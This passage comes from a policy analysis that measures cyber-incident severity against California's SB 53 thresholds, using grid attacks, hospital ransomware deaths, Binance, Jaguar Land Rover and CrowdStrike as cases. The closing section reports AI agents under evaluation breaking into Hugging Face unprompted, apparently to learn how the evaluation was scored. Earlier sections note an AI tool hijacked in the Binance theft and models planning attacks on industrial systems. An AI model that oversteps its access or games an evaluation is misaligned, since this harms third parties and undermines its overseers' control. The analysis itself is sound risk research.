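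Missiles and drones can have the same effect as these cyberattacks, and Russia uses them far more often. Ukraine's Ministry of Energy reported in its daily update, *Ситуація в енергосистемі на 18 грудня* (2025), that one night of attacks had left more than 180,000 customers without power, close to the total from the 2015 cyberattack. Russia has also combined the two methods. The Ukrainian energy company DTEK reported in *Enemy launches hacker attacks on the power system* (2022) that its computer systems came under cyberattack at the same time as missiles struck one of its power plants.

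A country already bombing power stations gains little from a brief outage caused by hackers. A criminal group or a state that wants to hide its role could gain much more, so the modest results in wartime Ukraine don't show how often such attackers would use hacking to cause outages if they could.

### Poland in December 2025

On 29 December 2025, in cold, snowy weather, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national cyber response team, describes the attackers' aim as purely destructive. The farms lost contact with the grid operators but kept generating electricity. At the heating plant, security software blocked the data-wiping malware.

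Early accounts said the attack had not interrupted any generation, but investigators later disclosed that it had also hit a smaller plant. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) says the attackers shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system there. Operators responded quickly, and the 50,000 residents who depend on the plant did not lose heating.

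The attackers had enough access that they could have stopped the farms from generating, but CERT Polska found that losing all 30 at once would not have destabilised the national grid. As in 2015, the methods were fairly ordinary. Many of the devices still had their factory passwords, and the remote-access accounts needed only a password.

Investigators disagree about who was responsible. CERT Polska blames the Russian group Berserk Bear, while ESET and Dragos blame Sandworm, the military hackers behind NotPetya and the attacks on Ukraine's grid.

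In August 2026 American authorities disrupted a China-backed operation that had targeted power companies, the Department of Energy and other organisations for years (Jones, 2026, *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure*). Long-term access of this kind is a warning sign because the attackers in both Ukraine and Poland spent months inside some of their victims' networks before they acted.

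### What the 2015 outage cost

There doesn't seem to be a published estimate of the cost of the 2015 outage, but a rough one is easy to make. Using three hours as the lower estimate and six as the upper, the attack caused

$$225{,}000 \times 3 \text{ to } 6 \text{ hours} \approx 0.7 \text{ to } 1.35 \text{ million customer-hours}$$

Economists price outages using the value of lost load, which is what a unit of electricity is worth to customers who unexpectedly go without it. In 2013 the consultancy London Economics estimated for the British government and energy regulator that this was about £17,000 per megawatt-hour at peak time on a winter weekday, or roughly $26 per kilowatt-hour. At that value, the outage cost about $18 million to $35 million if Ukrainian customers, including businesses, would have used an average of one kilowatt each.

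The British price is probably too high for Ukraine, where incomes are much lower. But the calculation leaves out repairs, and ICS-CERT found that the three companies were still operating under constraints two months later. Even ten times the upper estimate would be $350 million. Losses would have reached the $1 billion level in SB 53 only if each customer had lost about $740 an hour for six hours, and most of that would not have been property damage.

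At the same price, the hour-long outage in the 2016 attack cost about $5 million. If the attackers had damaged the station and its customers had stayed without power, the total would have reached $1 billion after about eight days. Ukrenergo could probably have rerouted supplies before then, but the difference in cost shows why it matters whether the attackers were aiming for lasting damage.

### What longer blackouts do

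In February 2021 a winter storm froze power plants and gas supplies in Texas. More than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, some for several days. The state health department counted 246 deaths from the storm, nearly two-thirds of them from exposure to cold. BuzzFeed News estimated about 700 deaths by analyzing excess mortality. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the economic loss at $80 billion to $130 billion.

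Texans who lost power went without it for an average of 42 hours, according to a University of Houston survey. For 4.5 million customers, that comes to about 190 million customer-hours. The method used above for Ukraine would put the cost at only $5 billion, far below the Dallas Fed's estimate. One reason for the gap is that the storm itself did much damage apart from the outages. Another is that the method uses a price based on short outages, which leaves out most of the harm that builds up during long ones. A house stays warm for a few hours after the heating stops, but after two days its pipes may have burst and the people inside may be dangerously cold.

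The harm from a blackout depends on its scale and the weather as well as its length. In August 2003 a software fault and overgrown trees led to a blackout that affected about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Canada. Most had power again within two days. Estimates of the American cost range from $4 billion to $10 billion, and a later study found about 90 extra deaths in New York City alone. That would exceed SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths, even though the weather was warm and the outage was fairly short. The Texas blackout affected far fewer people but cost at least eight times as much, because it lasted longer and came in freezing weather.

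A developer who needs a realistic estimate of the harm from a long blackout should start from these accidents and use the Ukrainian attacks to judge what hackers have achieved so far.

### Whether other grids would recover as fast

The Ukrainian utilities restored power quickly because the attackers had opened breakers but had not destroyed heavy equipment. Staff drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. The attack hit only local distribution networks, so it did not spread through the national grid. SANS and E-ISAC rated its effect on the power system as low, though they thought the utilities would probably rate it high or critical.

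Newer systems may be harder to restore. According to a press article reposted by Law in Action, hackers attacking an American or European grid would probably have to make a generator or transformer overheat. Michael Assante, who co-wrote the SANS and E-ISAC report, said in the article that this could put a substation out of action for days or weeks. A company that depends on automation may also have fewer people who can run its substations by hand.

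However, making equipment overheat is much harder than opening breakers, because attackers must first defeat its protective devices. If they only opened breakers, a well-staffed American company might recover about as fast as the Ukrainian ones did. The Polish attack also gives some reassurance about newer equipment. SecurityWeek explains that most industrial devices keep running in their last state when they lose contact with the control centre, so cutting communications does not by itself cut the power.

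A long blackout therefore probably requires damage to equipment that is slow to replace. Manufacturers build large transformers and generators to order, which takes months. None of the known cyberattacks on Ukraine's grid destroyed such equipment.

### From Ukraine to a $100 billion blackout

People who study AI risk use the Ukrainian attacks as a starting point for much larger scenarios. A 2024 threat model, which its author wrote in a two-week research sprint and calls tentative, examines whether a cyberattack on the American grid could cost more than $100 billion. It uses the 2016 malware as its main example of how hackers get from an office network to the breakers. It also gives 225,000 as the number of people affected by the Kyiv outage, which appears to be the figure for 2015.

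The $100 billion comes from a 2015 scenario by Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge. In the middle version, malware damages 50 generators and the grid serving the eastern two-thirds of the United States collapses. Restoring half of the power takes up to three days, and restoring 90 percent takes three weeks. Direct losses are $130 billion, and the five-year total is $544 billion, which reaches even the level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

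The threat model estimates that attackers would need to destroy about 400 generators, not 50. It presents a second route as more plausible, in which attackers use fewer generators to disturb the whole grid and cause blackouts, then repeat the attack just as power returns. Operators become afraid to reconnect anything until they have checked every site. The threat model compares this to Colonial Pipeline's precautionary shutdown, but Colonial was under less pressure to restart than a grid operator would be with hospitals and water systems failing.

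Van der Merwe's catastrophic grid attack, in which 100 million people lose power for a week, is far beyond anything that has happened. It comes to 16.8 billion person-hours without power. The 2015 outage in Ukraine came to at most 3.4 million, assuming each customer represented 2.5 people, so the catastrophic attack would be about 5,000 times as large. Van der Merwe accepts that such an attack is extremely difficult, and guesses that its probability is 0.1 to 1 percent a year. For a loss of $100 billion, the expected cost is $100 million to $1 billion a year. If AI made the attack ten times as likely, that would rise to between $1 billion and $10 billion a year.

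### What AI models can do now

According to the threat model, AI was still far from giving attackers meaningful help with this kind of attack, partly because models had too little knowledge of industrial controllers and the layout of particular grids. That judgment is now out of date, at least for planning. In October 2026 the security company Frenos published tests of ten models on planning attacks against industrial systems such as water treatment. Three produced a working plan in about 90 percent of attempts, according to *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026).

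Frenos gave the models information about their targets, so the tests did not measure whether a model could gather it. Gathering that information was the slow part of the 2015 attack. In a real attack, a model would also have to carry out its plan against defenders who may notice. But Frenos used a fairly simple setup, and its co-founder Harry Thomas said that better tools could improve the results. Thomas also pointed out that long waits are no obstacle for AI, which could matter a great deal for attacks that take months to prepare.

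Robert Lee, the chief executive of Dragos and another author of the SANS and E-ISAC report, takes a middle position on AI-assisted cyberattacks in general. He told the Financial Times that the threat is "not as bad as people want to imagine" but also "worse than most people realise" (Wilson, 2026, *The AI cyber threat is already here*). He thinks defenders can win but does not expect them to. According to Wilson, Lee is one of many specialists who believe the AI industry's attention to worst cases distracts from the attacks that criminals and states already carry out with AI. Dragos sells protection against such attacks, so Lee has a commercial reason to stress them.

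Lee's concern has some arithmetic support. About 30 outages a year like the one in 2015, at $35 million each, would cost about $1 billion, the same as the expected annual loss from a 1 percent yearly chance of a $100 billion attack. Each outage alone would cost far less than $1 billion, so a developer who looked only for catastrophic incidents would miss all of them.

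## Deaths linked to ransomware in hospitals

Ransomware attacks on hospitals have probably killed dozens of people, but there is no good evidence that any single attack killed 50. The best study attributes 69 to 76 deaths to attacks on American hospitals over six years, or about one per attack. It covers only patients on Medicare, the US government health insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over.

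None of the five incidents usually used to anchor severity levels has a large known death toll, so a level measured in deaths has to be based on hospital attacks. Investigators have linked very few individual deaths to an attack, and most of the evidence is statistical.

### What investigators concluded about individual deaths

In September 2020, ransomware disabled servers at Düsseldorf's University Hospital in Germany. An ambulance took a woman in a life-threatening condition to Wuppertal instead, about 32 kilometres away. Doctors could not start treating her for an hour, and she died, SecurityWeek reported. Prosecutors opened a negligent manslaughter investigation, and the New York Times called hers the first known death from a cyberattack.

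Two months later Markus Hartmann, the chief public prosecutor in Cologne, concluded that the hackers were not responsible for the death, as Fortune (2020) noted in a correction of the early reports. His team had consulted doctors, examined the autopsy results and reconstructed events minute by minute. Schneier on Security's *On That Dusseldorf Hospital Ransomware Attack and the Resultant Death* (2020) quotes a WIRED interview in which Hartmann said the woman was so ill that she would have died at any hospital. To prove causation, prosecutors would have needed to show only that the attack hastened her death, even by a few hours.

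The original account of the German death is still repeated without the correction. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 59 studies of such attacks, and its introduction mentions the news reports of the death but not the prosecutor's conclusion.

In July 2019 Teiranni Kidd gave birth to a daughter, Nicko Silar, at Springhill Medical Center in Alabama during a ransomware attack. Nicko died at nine months. Kidd sued, claiming that the hospital had not told her about the attack and that failed equipment had kept the doctor from monitoring the baby properly during delivery (SecurityWeek's *Suit Blames Baby's Death on Cyberattack at Alabama Hospital*). SecureWorld (2024) reported that the doctor had called the outcome "preventable" in a text message and that the hospital denied the claims. The two sides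 settled in April 2024, though Kidd later asked the court to enforce the agreement because the hospital had allegedly not paid (This Week Health's *Hospital Allegedly Skirting Ransomware Death Suit Settlement*). Because they settled, no court decided whether the attack caused the death.

The firmest official link comes from London. On 3 June 2024, ransomware hit Synnovis, which tests blood and other samples for hospitals and family doctors. The attack delayed more than 11,000 appointments and procedures (NHS England, *Synnovis cyber incident*, 2025). A year later, King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust confirmed that the attack had contributed to a patient's death (Claims Journal, *Cyberattack on UK Health Firm Contributed to Patient Death*, 2025). In its review of the patient's care, the trust found "a number of contributing factors", including a long wait for a blood test result (Digital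 Health, *Patient death linked to cyber attack on NHS pathology provider*, 2025). The finding does not establish whether the patient would have survived with a faster result.

BOOM's *UK Hospital Cyberattack Leads To Patient Death And Major Service Disruption* reports that the Health Service Journal counted nearly 600 patient care incidents linked to the Synnovis attack, 170 of which caused some harm. Serious injuries count toward the threshold in California's SB 53, so the attack would have reached it if more than 50 of the harmed patients had been seriously injured, but "some harm" can mean much less than serious injury.

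An attack can also contribute to a death without interrupting treatment. A hacker stole therapy notes from Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy provider, and blackmailed the patients. Straw and colleagues report that the attack contributed to one patient's suicide.

### How the Medicare study works

In *Hacked to Pieces?*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) looked for deaths in hospital records instead of investigating individual cases. They built a database of ransomware attacks from 2016 to 2021 and linked it to Medicare's records of hospital stays. In an earlier version of the paper, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay identified 74 attacks that affected 163 hospitals.

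The number of patients at attacked hospitals fell by 17 to 24 percent in the first week and recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). It was not obvious that more patients would die, since some research suggests that American hospitals overtreat people. One study found that heart patients received less intensive treatment while senior doctors were away at conferences, but were no more likely to die.

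Simply comparing death rates before and during an attack would be misleading, because hospitals turn ambulances away and so treat different kinds of patients. The researchers therefore concentrated on people who were already in hospital when the attack began. A simplified version of their equation is

$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{Exposed} + \beta_2\,\text{Attacked} + \beta_3\,(\text{Exposed} \times \text{Attacked}) + \text{controls} + \varepsilon$$

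Here $Y$ is 1 if the patient died in hospital and 0 otherwise. $\text{Exposed}$ is 1 for patients who were still in hospital on the day of the attack, and 0 for those who arrived in the five weeks before the attack and whose stay ended before it. $\text{Attacked}$ is 1 if the patient was at the attacked hospital. The controls include age, chronic illnesses and intensive care, and $\varepsilon$ is random variation.

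Patients still in hospital on any given day tend to be sicker than those who have already left. This is also true at hospitals without an attack, so $\beta_1$ accounts for the difference. The coefficient $\beta_3$ is the extra risk of dying for patients in hospital during an attack.

Neprash and colleagues found that the risk of dying rose by 1.27 percentage points compared with similar hospitals in the same state but a different region, and by 1.40 points compared with hospitals that were attacked at least five weeks later. Average mortality in the data was about 3.7 percent, so the published paper gives the relative increase as 34 to 38 percent.

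That percentage overstates the relative increase in risk for the exposed patients, who were sicker than average, though this does not change the number of extra deaths. At the comparison hospitals, before adjustment for illness, patients still in hospital on the day of the attack were 2 to 3 percentage points more likely to die than those whose stay had ended. This suggests that about 6 percent of the exposed patients would have died without the attack, and that the attack raised their risk of death by roughly a fifth to a quarter.

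### How firm the result is

The result does not depend on one or two huge attacks. When the researchers left out the attacks on Universal Health Services and the Hackensack hospitals, the increases were 1.15 and 1.26 points, though the smaller increase is significant only at the 10 percent level. In the earlier version, the effect was larger in the 31 attacks that led hospitals to divert ambulances or delay scheduled care, as one would expect if the disruption was the cause. It was also larger for Black patients, at more than 2 points.

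The main reason for doubt is that the earlier version found no significant increase in deaths within 30 days. Some of the patients who died in hospital may have been likely to die within a few weeks anyway, at home or in a hospice, in which case the attacks brought those deaths forward or changed where they happened. However, the 30-day estimate is imprecise. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.8 points to a rise of about 1.2, so it does not rule out the 0.77-point increase that the same version found for deaths in hospital.

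Straw and colleagues give the published estimate as 69 to 76 Medicare deaths, about one a month. Many articles, including ThreatDown's on the study, still use the earlier estimate of 42 to 67. Dividing each number by the matching increase in risk gives about 5,400 exposed patients in both versions. The newer estimate is higher because the estimated risk rose, not because the researchers found more patients.

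The range of 69 to 76 deaths reflects only the choice of comparison group, so it understates the uncertainty. Including the published margins of error widens the estimate for the same 5,400 patients to about 20 to 120 deaths.

The total also excludes younger patients, Medicare patients with private plans, and anyone who arrived during the attack or went to another hospital because of it. The earlier version found a death rate about half a percentage point higher among patients admitted in the first week of an attack, but that result is harder to interpret because the mix of patients may have changed. The true number of deaths among all patients could easily be two or three times the Medicare figure.

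### Deaths at nearby hospitals

When a hospital turns patients away, nearby hospitals receive them. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, by Dameff and colleagues, found that emergency departments near an attacked hospital had more ambulance arrivals, longer waits and more patients who left on their own initiative.

Straw and colleagues summarise a study by Pham and colleagues of people whose hearts stopped outside hospital and who were taken to hospitals near an attacked one. Among these patients, survival with good brain function fell from 40 percent to 4.5 percent. One survivor among 22 patients would give a rate of 4.5 percent, so the number of patients was probably very small. The fall is a reason to investigate further, but it would be wrong to apply it to other attacks.

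Neprash and colleagues found no significant increase in deaths among patients already in neighbouring hospitals. When they defined neighbours as all other hospitals in the attacked hospital's region and compared them with similar hospitals elsewhere in the state, they estimated that the death rate rose by 0.13 points, with a confidence interval extending up to about 0.4. Neighbouring hospitals can have far more patients than the attacked one, so an effect too small to detect could still mean several deaths. The estimate also excludes the people most likely to be harmed by ambulance diversions, because they were not yet in hospital.

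Straw and colleagues reviewed a study that compared whole years with and without an attack and found no difference in mortality. This comparison could easily miss a short rise in deaths, because a 35 percent increase lasting three weeks would raise the annual total by only about 2 percent.

Some research suggests that harm can outlast the attack. A 2019 Vanderbilt University study found up to 36 extra deaths per 10,000 heart attacks a year at hospitals that had suffered a data breach, as Krebs on Security (2019) reported. The researchers attributed the increase to security measures that hospitals introduced afterwards. But the government's list of breaches includes incidents such as lost laptops, so this is weak evidence about ransomware.

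A US government team studied an attack in Vermont less directly, by linking the strain on hospitals to excess deaths two, four and six weeks later, according to a Verge article reposted by Gulf News Blog as *The pandemic revealed the health risks of hospital ransomware attacks* (2021). This supports the idea that more people die when hospitals are overloaded, but the team did not count deaths from the attack.

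### Whether one attack could kill 50 people

The Medicare estimate exceeds 50 deaths only because it adds up six years of attacks, whereas SB 53's threshold applies to a single incident. The estimate averages about one death per attack across 74 attacks, or about three if the true total is three times as high.

The largest attack in the earlier version affected 22 hospitals. The average attacked hospital had about 33 exposed Medicare patients, so 22 hospitals would have had about 730. At the average increase in risk, about 10 of them would have died because of the attack. Tripling that to include other patients gives about 30 deaths, which is still below California's threshold and far below the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

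To cause 51 Medicare deaths, an attack would have to disrupt about 110 to 120 average hospitals at once. If total deaths are three times Medicare deaths, disrupting about 40 hospitals would be enough to cause 51 deaths among all patients. An attack on a large hospital chain or a supplier shared by many hospitals could plausibly do this. CommonSpirit Health, the second-largest American chain, suffered a ransomware attack in 2022, after the study period. At one of its hospitals in Washington state, emergency nurses overwhelmed by the number of patients called 911 for help.

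These calculations assume that patients at every hospital face the same added risk. If neighbouring hospitals were also disrupted, patients would have fewer places to go, so the risk might be higher. Rural patients are especially exposed, because the nearest hospital not under attack is typically four to seven times as far away for them as for city patients.

### Identified victims and statistical deaths

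Investigators examined the care of one patient affected by the Synnovis attack and concluded that the attack contributed to the patient's death. The Medicare deaths, by contrast, are a statistical estimate. About 5,400 Medicare patients were in hospital when an attack began, and roughly 390 of them died. Perhaps 320 would have died anyway, so about 70 more died than expected, but nobody can tell which deaths the attacks caused.

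In an ordinary American civil case, a family suing over a death has to show that the attack more likely than not caused it. On these numbers, the chance that an attack caused any particular death is less than one in five, so the family would need medical evidence about that patient. A statistical estimate can be good evidence that attacks kill people without proving that an attack caused a particular death.

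Counting only identified victims would greatly underestimate the number of deaths. Staff usually report adverse events through the same computer systems that the attack has disabled, and some told Straw and colleagues that they were afraid to report problems. Jeff Tully, a co-author of both their review and the study of neighbouring emergency departments, told Michigan Public (2023) that damaged record systems are one reason there is so little data on individual patients. Straw and colleagues therefore also searched Reddit, where staff described several deaths, but did not verify these accounts.

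SB 53 concerns foreseeable risk, so a developer estimating future harm does not need to name the victims. Statistical deaths are the better measure for this purpose. They are also the right measure for company frameworks, because a limit on identified deaths would exclude most of the harm.

Neither kind of figure is available quickly:

| Event | Finding | Time until the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Düsseldorf, September 2020 | The attack did not cause the death | Two months |
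| Synnovis, June 2024 | The attack contributed to one death | One year |
| Springhill, July 2019 | Settlement, with no ruling on the cause | Nearly five years |
| US hospital attacks, 2016 to 2021 | 69 to 76 Medicare deaths | At least four years after the last attack |

Research on longer-term effects is only beginning. In July 2026 the University of Minnesota announced a $2.4 million federal grant for Neprash to study how ransomware attacks affect rural hospitals and those that serve many poor patients (McDill, 2026, *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks*).

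Waiting for more data would not always help, because a single attack may affect too few patients for any extra deaths to be detected. Among the 730 Medicare patients in the 22-hospital attack, about 45 would normally have died, and chance could easily change that by six or seven, so ten extra deaths would be hard to distinguish from chance. Fifty extra deaths among 4,000 patients would be much clearer, since about 240 would normally die and chance would typically change that by about 15.

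A regulator who needs an answer within days could multiply the number of patients in the affected hospitals by the increase in risk of death from the Medicare study. For 4,000 Medicare patients, that gives 51 to 56 expected deaths. The estimate would be rough and would not prove that the attack killed anyone, but it would show which attacks need a full investigation.

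## Binance, Jaguar Land Rover, CrowdStrike and Hugging Face: loss compared with seriousness

Four incidents since 2024 suggest that the size of an incident's losses is a poor guide to its seriousness. Thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but the theft transferred money rather than destroying it. A faulty CrowdStrike software update cost large American companies about $5.4 billion, although nobody had attacked them. The known losses were small when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, but that incident is the most directly relevant to AI thresholds.

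Binance estimated its own loss. The figure for Jaguar Land Rover comes from the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that rates the severity of cyber incidents, and the one for CrowdStrike comes from Parametrix, a company that models computer outages for insurers.

| Incident | Cause | Estimated loss | Source of estimate | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binance, October 2026 | Theft, which the FBI blames on North Korea | $6.3 billion | Binance | Attackers hijacked one of the exchange's AI tools |
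| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | Attack that stopped car production | £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion), UK only | Cyber Monitoring Centre | None known |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Faulty update to security software | $5.4 billion, large US companies only | Parametrix | None known |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Break-in by OpenAI's agents during an evaluation | No known estimate | None | Agents carried out the attack |

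### What the thieves took from Binance

Binance's investigation traced the theft to June, when an engineer installed a tampered copy of a popular AI coding tool (Greig, 2026, *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*). In September a second engineer downloaded malicious code during a fake job interview. On 20 October the attackers used that engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take over the computers of two colleagues who worked on the exchange's wallets (AsiaOne, 2026, *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack*). Nine days later they spent nearly four hours moving money out. North Korea denies involvement.

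AI seems to have played a small part in the Binance theft. Binance lists compromised AI tools as one of five techniques, and the security executive Ori Segal argued in the Jerusalem Post in November 2026 that the other steps needed no AI. The thieves then moved the money through about 12,000 wallets. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that Tom Robinson of Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, thought this was ordinary automation with human oversight and probably not an AI agent. The case therefore supports the claim that a company's own AI tools give attackers another way in more than it supports the claim that AI models give attackers new abilities.

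The $6.3 billion figure is much more certain than any total for NotPetya or WannaCry, because an exchange can count the missing coins and look up their price. Binance published it within hours in its *Security Incident Update*. The exchange's final loss is less certain. Other companies helped it freeze about $2.85 billion. The Associated Press' *FBI says US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency* (2026) reports that by 12 November the American authorities had court permission to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion, and that a judge would normally decide who has a valid claim to such money.

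Binance had not recovered the stolen coins when Cabral (2026), in *Binance lifts crypto withdrawal freeze as '$6.3bn theft recovery complete'*, reported on 27 November that user assets were fully backed. Five days later, The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026) described the return of about $28 million, less than half a percent of the total, as the first major recovery. Even if Binance gets back all the stolen money that has been frozen, it will still have lost about $3.5 billion.

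Customers could not access their accounts for a few days, but they did not lose their savings. By early November Binance had replaced 98 percent of the missing assets from its own funds, according to AFP's *Binance reveals hackers used fake job interviews, malicious code in $6-bn heist* (2026). After the exchange reopened, customers withdrew $3.6 billion more than they deposited, according to The Straits Times' *Binance details US$3.6 billion in net outflows after cyber theft* (2026). These withdrawals do not add to the loss, because the customers still own what they withdrew.

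### Theft moves wealth

The coins stolen from Binance kept their value, so the theft did not make the world as a whole $6.3 billion poorer. NotPetya, by contrast, ruined computers rather than transferring them to someone else. Gordon Tullock argued in *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967) that the cost of theft to society lies mainly in what thieves spend on stealing and owners spend on protecting themselves. For Binance, those costs include the attackers' months of work, rebuilt computer systems, the investigation and the days when customers could not trade. Nobody has published a total for them, but they are probably a small fraction of $6.3 billion.

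Theft can still be harmful, depending on who loses the money and who gets it. In 2014 the Japanese exchange Mt. Gox went bankrupt after losing bitcoins then worth a little under $500 million. That was less than a tenth of Binance's loss, but many customers waited about ten years to get anything back. Binance was rich enough to pay its customers, but a smaller exchange would have collapsed after the same loss.

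Who receives the money matters even more in this case. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI deputy director quoted by Greig, said that North Korea uses stolen money to fund its weapons of mass destruction programme. The Bank of Korea, South Korea's central bank, estimates the North's yearly output at roughly $30 billion. The $3.5 billion that nobody has frozen is more than a tenth of that, though professional money launderers keep a share. A transfer of this size to a nuclear-armed state could do more harm than the destruction of $6.3 billion worth of office computers, but the amount stolen does not measure that harm.

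### Whether the theft would count under SB 53

The Binance theft meets the money condition in California's SB 53 more clearly than most past attacks do. Stolen cryptocurrency should count as lost property. Binance reimbursed its customers with its own assets, so the loss moved to Binance but did not disappear. Even the lowest plausible loss, $3.5 billion, is more than three times the $1 billion threshold. The theft also looks like a single incident, because one group stole all the cryptocurrency from one company in one night.

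It is odd that theft qualifies so easily, since the act probably leaves out most lost factory output, which does make society poorer.

The Binance theft does not meet the act's requirement on the role of AI, because people planned and directed it and no model acted without meaningful human oversight. If an AI agent had carried out the same theft by itself, it would probably have counted, because theft is among the crimes listed in the act. A developer can use Binance to judge how much an autonomous theft might take, but not how likely a model is to attempt one.

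### How the Jaguar Land Rover estimate counts suppliers

Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), one of Britain's largest carmakers, shut down its computer systems after hackers got into them at the end of August 2025. Its British factories stopped production for about five weeks and began to restart in stages on 8 October. As with Colonial Pipeline, some of the loss came from a shutdown the company ordered.

The Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated in October 2025 that the attack would cost the UK £1.9 billion, within a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, and affect more than 5,000 organisations. It included three groups:

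- JLR itself, which would bear more than half of the cost
- its suppliers, including the companies that supply those suppliers
- dealers and other businesses that depend on JLR's production.

For JLR, the Centre started with lost production of nearly 5,000 cars a week. It put the weekly loss at £108 million in profit and in fixed costs, such as wages and rent, that a company pays even when it produces nothing. JLR's share of the total is at least £950 million, which equals nearly nine weeks of complete stoppage at that rate. The factories stopped completely for only about five weeks, so much of the remaining loss comes from a slow recovery, which the Centre assumed would last until January 2026.

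Adding up lost sales at every company in the supply chain would count the same goods more than once. If JLR cancels an order for a £500 car seat, and the seat maker would have bought £200 of foam and fabric to make it, the two suppliers lose £700 in sales, but the economy loses only one £500 seat. Counting each company's lost profit and fixed costs instead avoids this problem, because it excludes the £200 the seat maker no longer spends on materials.

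Businesses other than JLR bore at most £950 million of the loss, an average of no more than £190,000 each across 5,000 businesses. A large parts maker could absorb such a loss, but a small workshop that sells only to JLR's suppliers might not survive it. The Crosignani study of NotPetya had to infer this kind of indirect loss from the profits of big listed companies, so it would have missed most of these firms.

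Official statistics support the estimate for JLR itself. The UK's Office for National Statistics reported that the fall in car production took 0.17 percentage points off the country's output in September 2025. That is roughly £400 million, close to the £470 million JLR would lose in a month at the estimated £108 million a week. The supplier losses are harder to check. The total could be too high if JLR later made up some of the lost production. It also leaves out losses in other countries, where some of JLR's factories stopped too.

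The JLR attack cost about $2.5 billion, well above the $1 billion level, but little of the loss was damage to property. JLR reported £196 million (about $260 million) in exceptional costs from the attack for the quarter to September, which is the closest published figure to a repair bill. There is also no sign that AI played a part. The loss was about 20 times the government's estimate of WannaCry's cost to the NHS. Few people would call the JLR attack 20 times as serious, though, because its main effect on customers was a longer wait for cars, while WannaCry disrupted urgent cancer referrals.

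### The accident that cost more than most attacks

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to software that protects Windows computers. The update needed 21 pieces of data but the software expected only 20, and computers crashed when the software tried to read the 21st. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within about 80 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already disabled 8.5 million machines, fewer than 1 percent of those running Windows. Many would not start normally, so staff had to repair them one at a time.

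Parametrix's $5.4 billion estimate covers only the direct losses of Fortune 500 companies, the 500 largest American companies by revenue, excluding Microsoft. About a quarter of these companies were affected, with an average loss of roughly $44 million each. Health care and banking accounted for more than half of the total, and six airlines for about $860 million. Parametrix modeled typical losses rather than counting actual ones. Delta Air Lines alone put its cost at about $500 million, more than half of Parametrix's estimate for all six airlines.

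The worldwide loss from the CrowdStrike outage must have been higher than the Fortune 500 figure, which leaves out most of the world's companies, hospitals and government offices. Parametrix's chief executive, Jonatan Hatzor, suggested it was about $15 billion. The Fortune 500 figure alone is above most estimates for WannaCry, Colonial Pipeline, Stuxnet and the Ukrainian power cuts, and Hatzor's is also above the $10 billion usually given for NotPetya.

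A loss of several billion dollars is not evidence that anyone had a dangerous ability. CrowdStrike's engineers used no exploit and did not intend harm. They had a trusted way to change software on millions of computers at once, and the testing was inadequate. A developer who sees a $5 billion loss in a list of incidents needs to know its cause before drawing any conclusion about attackers.

The CrowdStrike accident is still useful for estimating what an attack could cost, as the Texas blackout is for attacks on a power grid. NotPetya also spread through updates to a trusted program. Attackers who controlled CrowdStrike's updates could have destroyed data and kept the company from withdrawing the bad version. The 2024 outage is therefore closer to a lower bound for such an attack than to a worst case.

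It also provides a check on the cost per computer, which matters so much in estimates of what a future worm would do. Dividing Hatzor's $15 billion by 8.5 million machines gives

$$\frac{\$15\text{ billion}}{8.5\text{ million}} \approx \$1{,}800$$

Halstead and Righetti derived a cost of $17,000 per machine from NotPetya. At that rate, the CrowdStrike outage would have cost about $145 billion, and nobody has suggested it cost that much. A wiper does more damage than a crash, so the outage's $1,800 per machine is probably too low for a destructive worm. But it is close to the $2,800 or less per machine in the Lloyd's scenarios, and it gives reason to doubt that $17,000 would hold across millions of machines.

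The outage also reached far more hospitals than any ransomware attack in the Medicare study. Jeff Tully, Christian Dameff and colleagues reported in *JAMA Network Open* in 2025 that 759 of 2,232 American hospitals had measurable network disruptions that day. Most affected services came back within six hours, whereas ransomware can disrupt a hospital for weeks. CrowdStrike rejected the findings, partly because the researchers had not confirmed that the affected networks used its software. Nobody seems to have estimated deaths from the outage, so it may have caused some that no cost estimate includes.

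The CrowdStrike outage cost at least five times the $1 billion threshold in California's SB 53, yet few people remember it as a catastrophe, which could mean the threshold is too low. However, SB 53 requires companies only to plan and disclose, so it makes sense to set its threshold below what most people would call catastrophic. The argument for a higher threshold is stronger when reaching it would stop a company from releasing a model.

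The law also has a gap for accidents. If an AI agent wrote and released an equally faulty update that nobody checked, the loss could be the same and the lack of human oversight would be clear. But SB 53 would probably not cover the incident unless the agent had also escaped its developer's control, because an accident is not a cyberattack or a theft.

### Hugging Face and harm that did not happen

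In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face without being told to. In August, METR reported after a brief independent investigation that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. There are no known deaths and no published estimate of the financial loss. OpenAI's own losses, including a pause in some training, resulted from its careful response.

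OpenAI nevertheless called the break-in a "warning shot". The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

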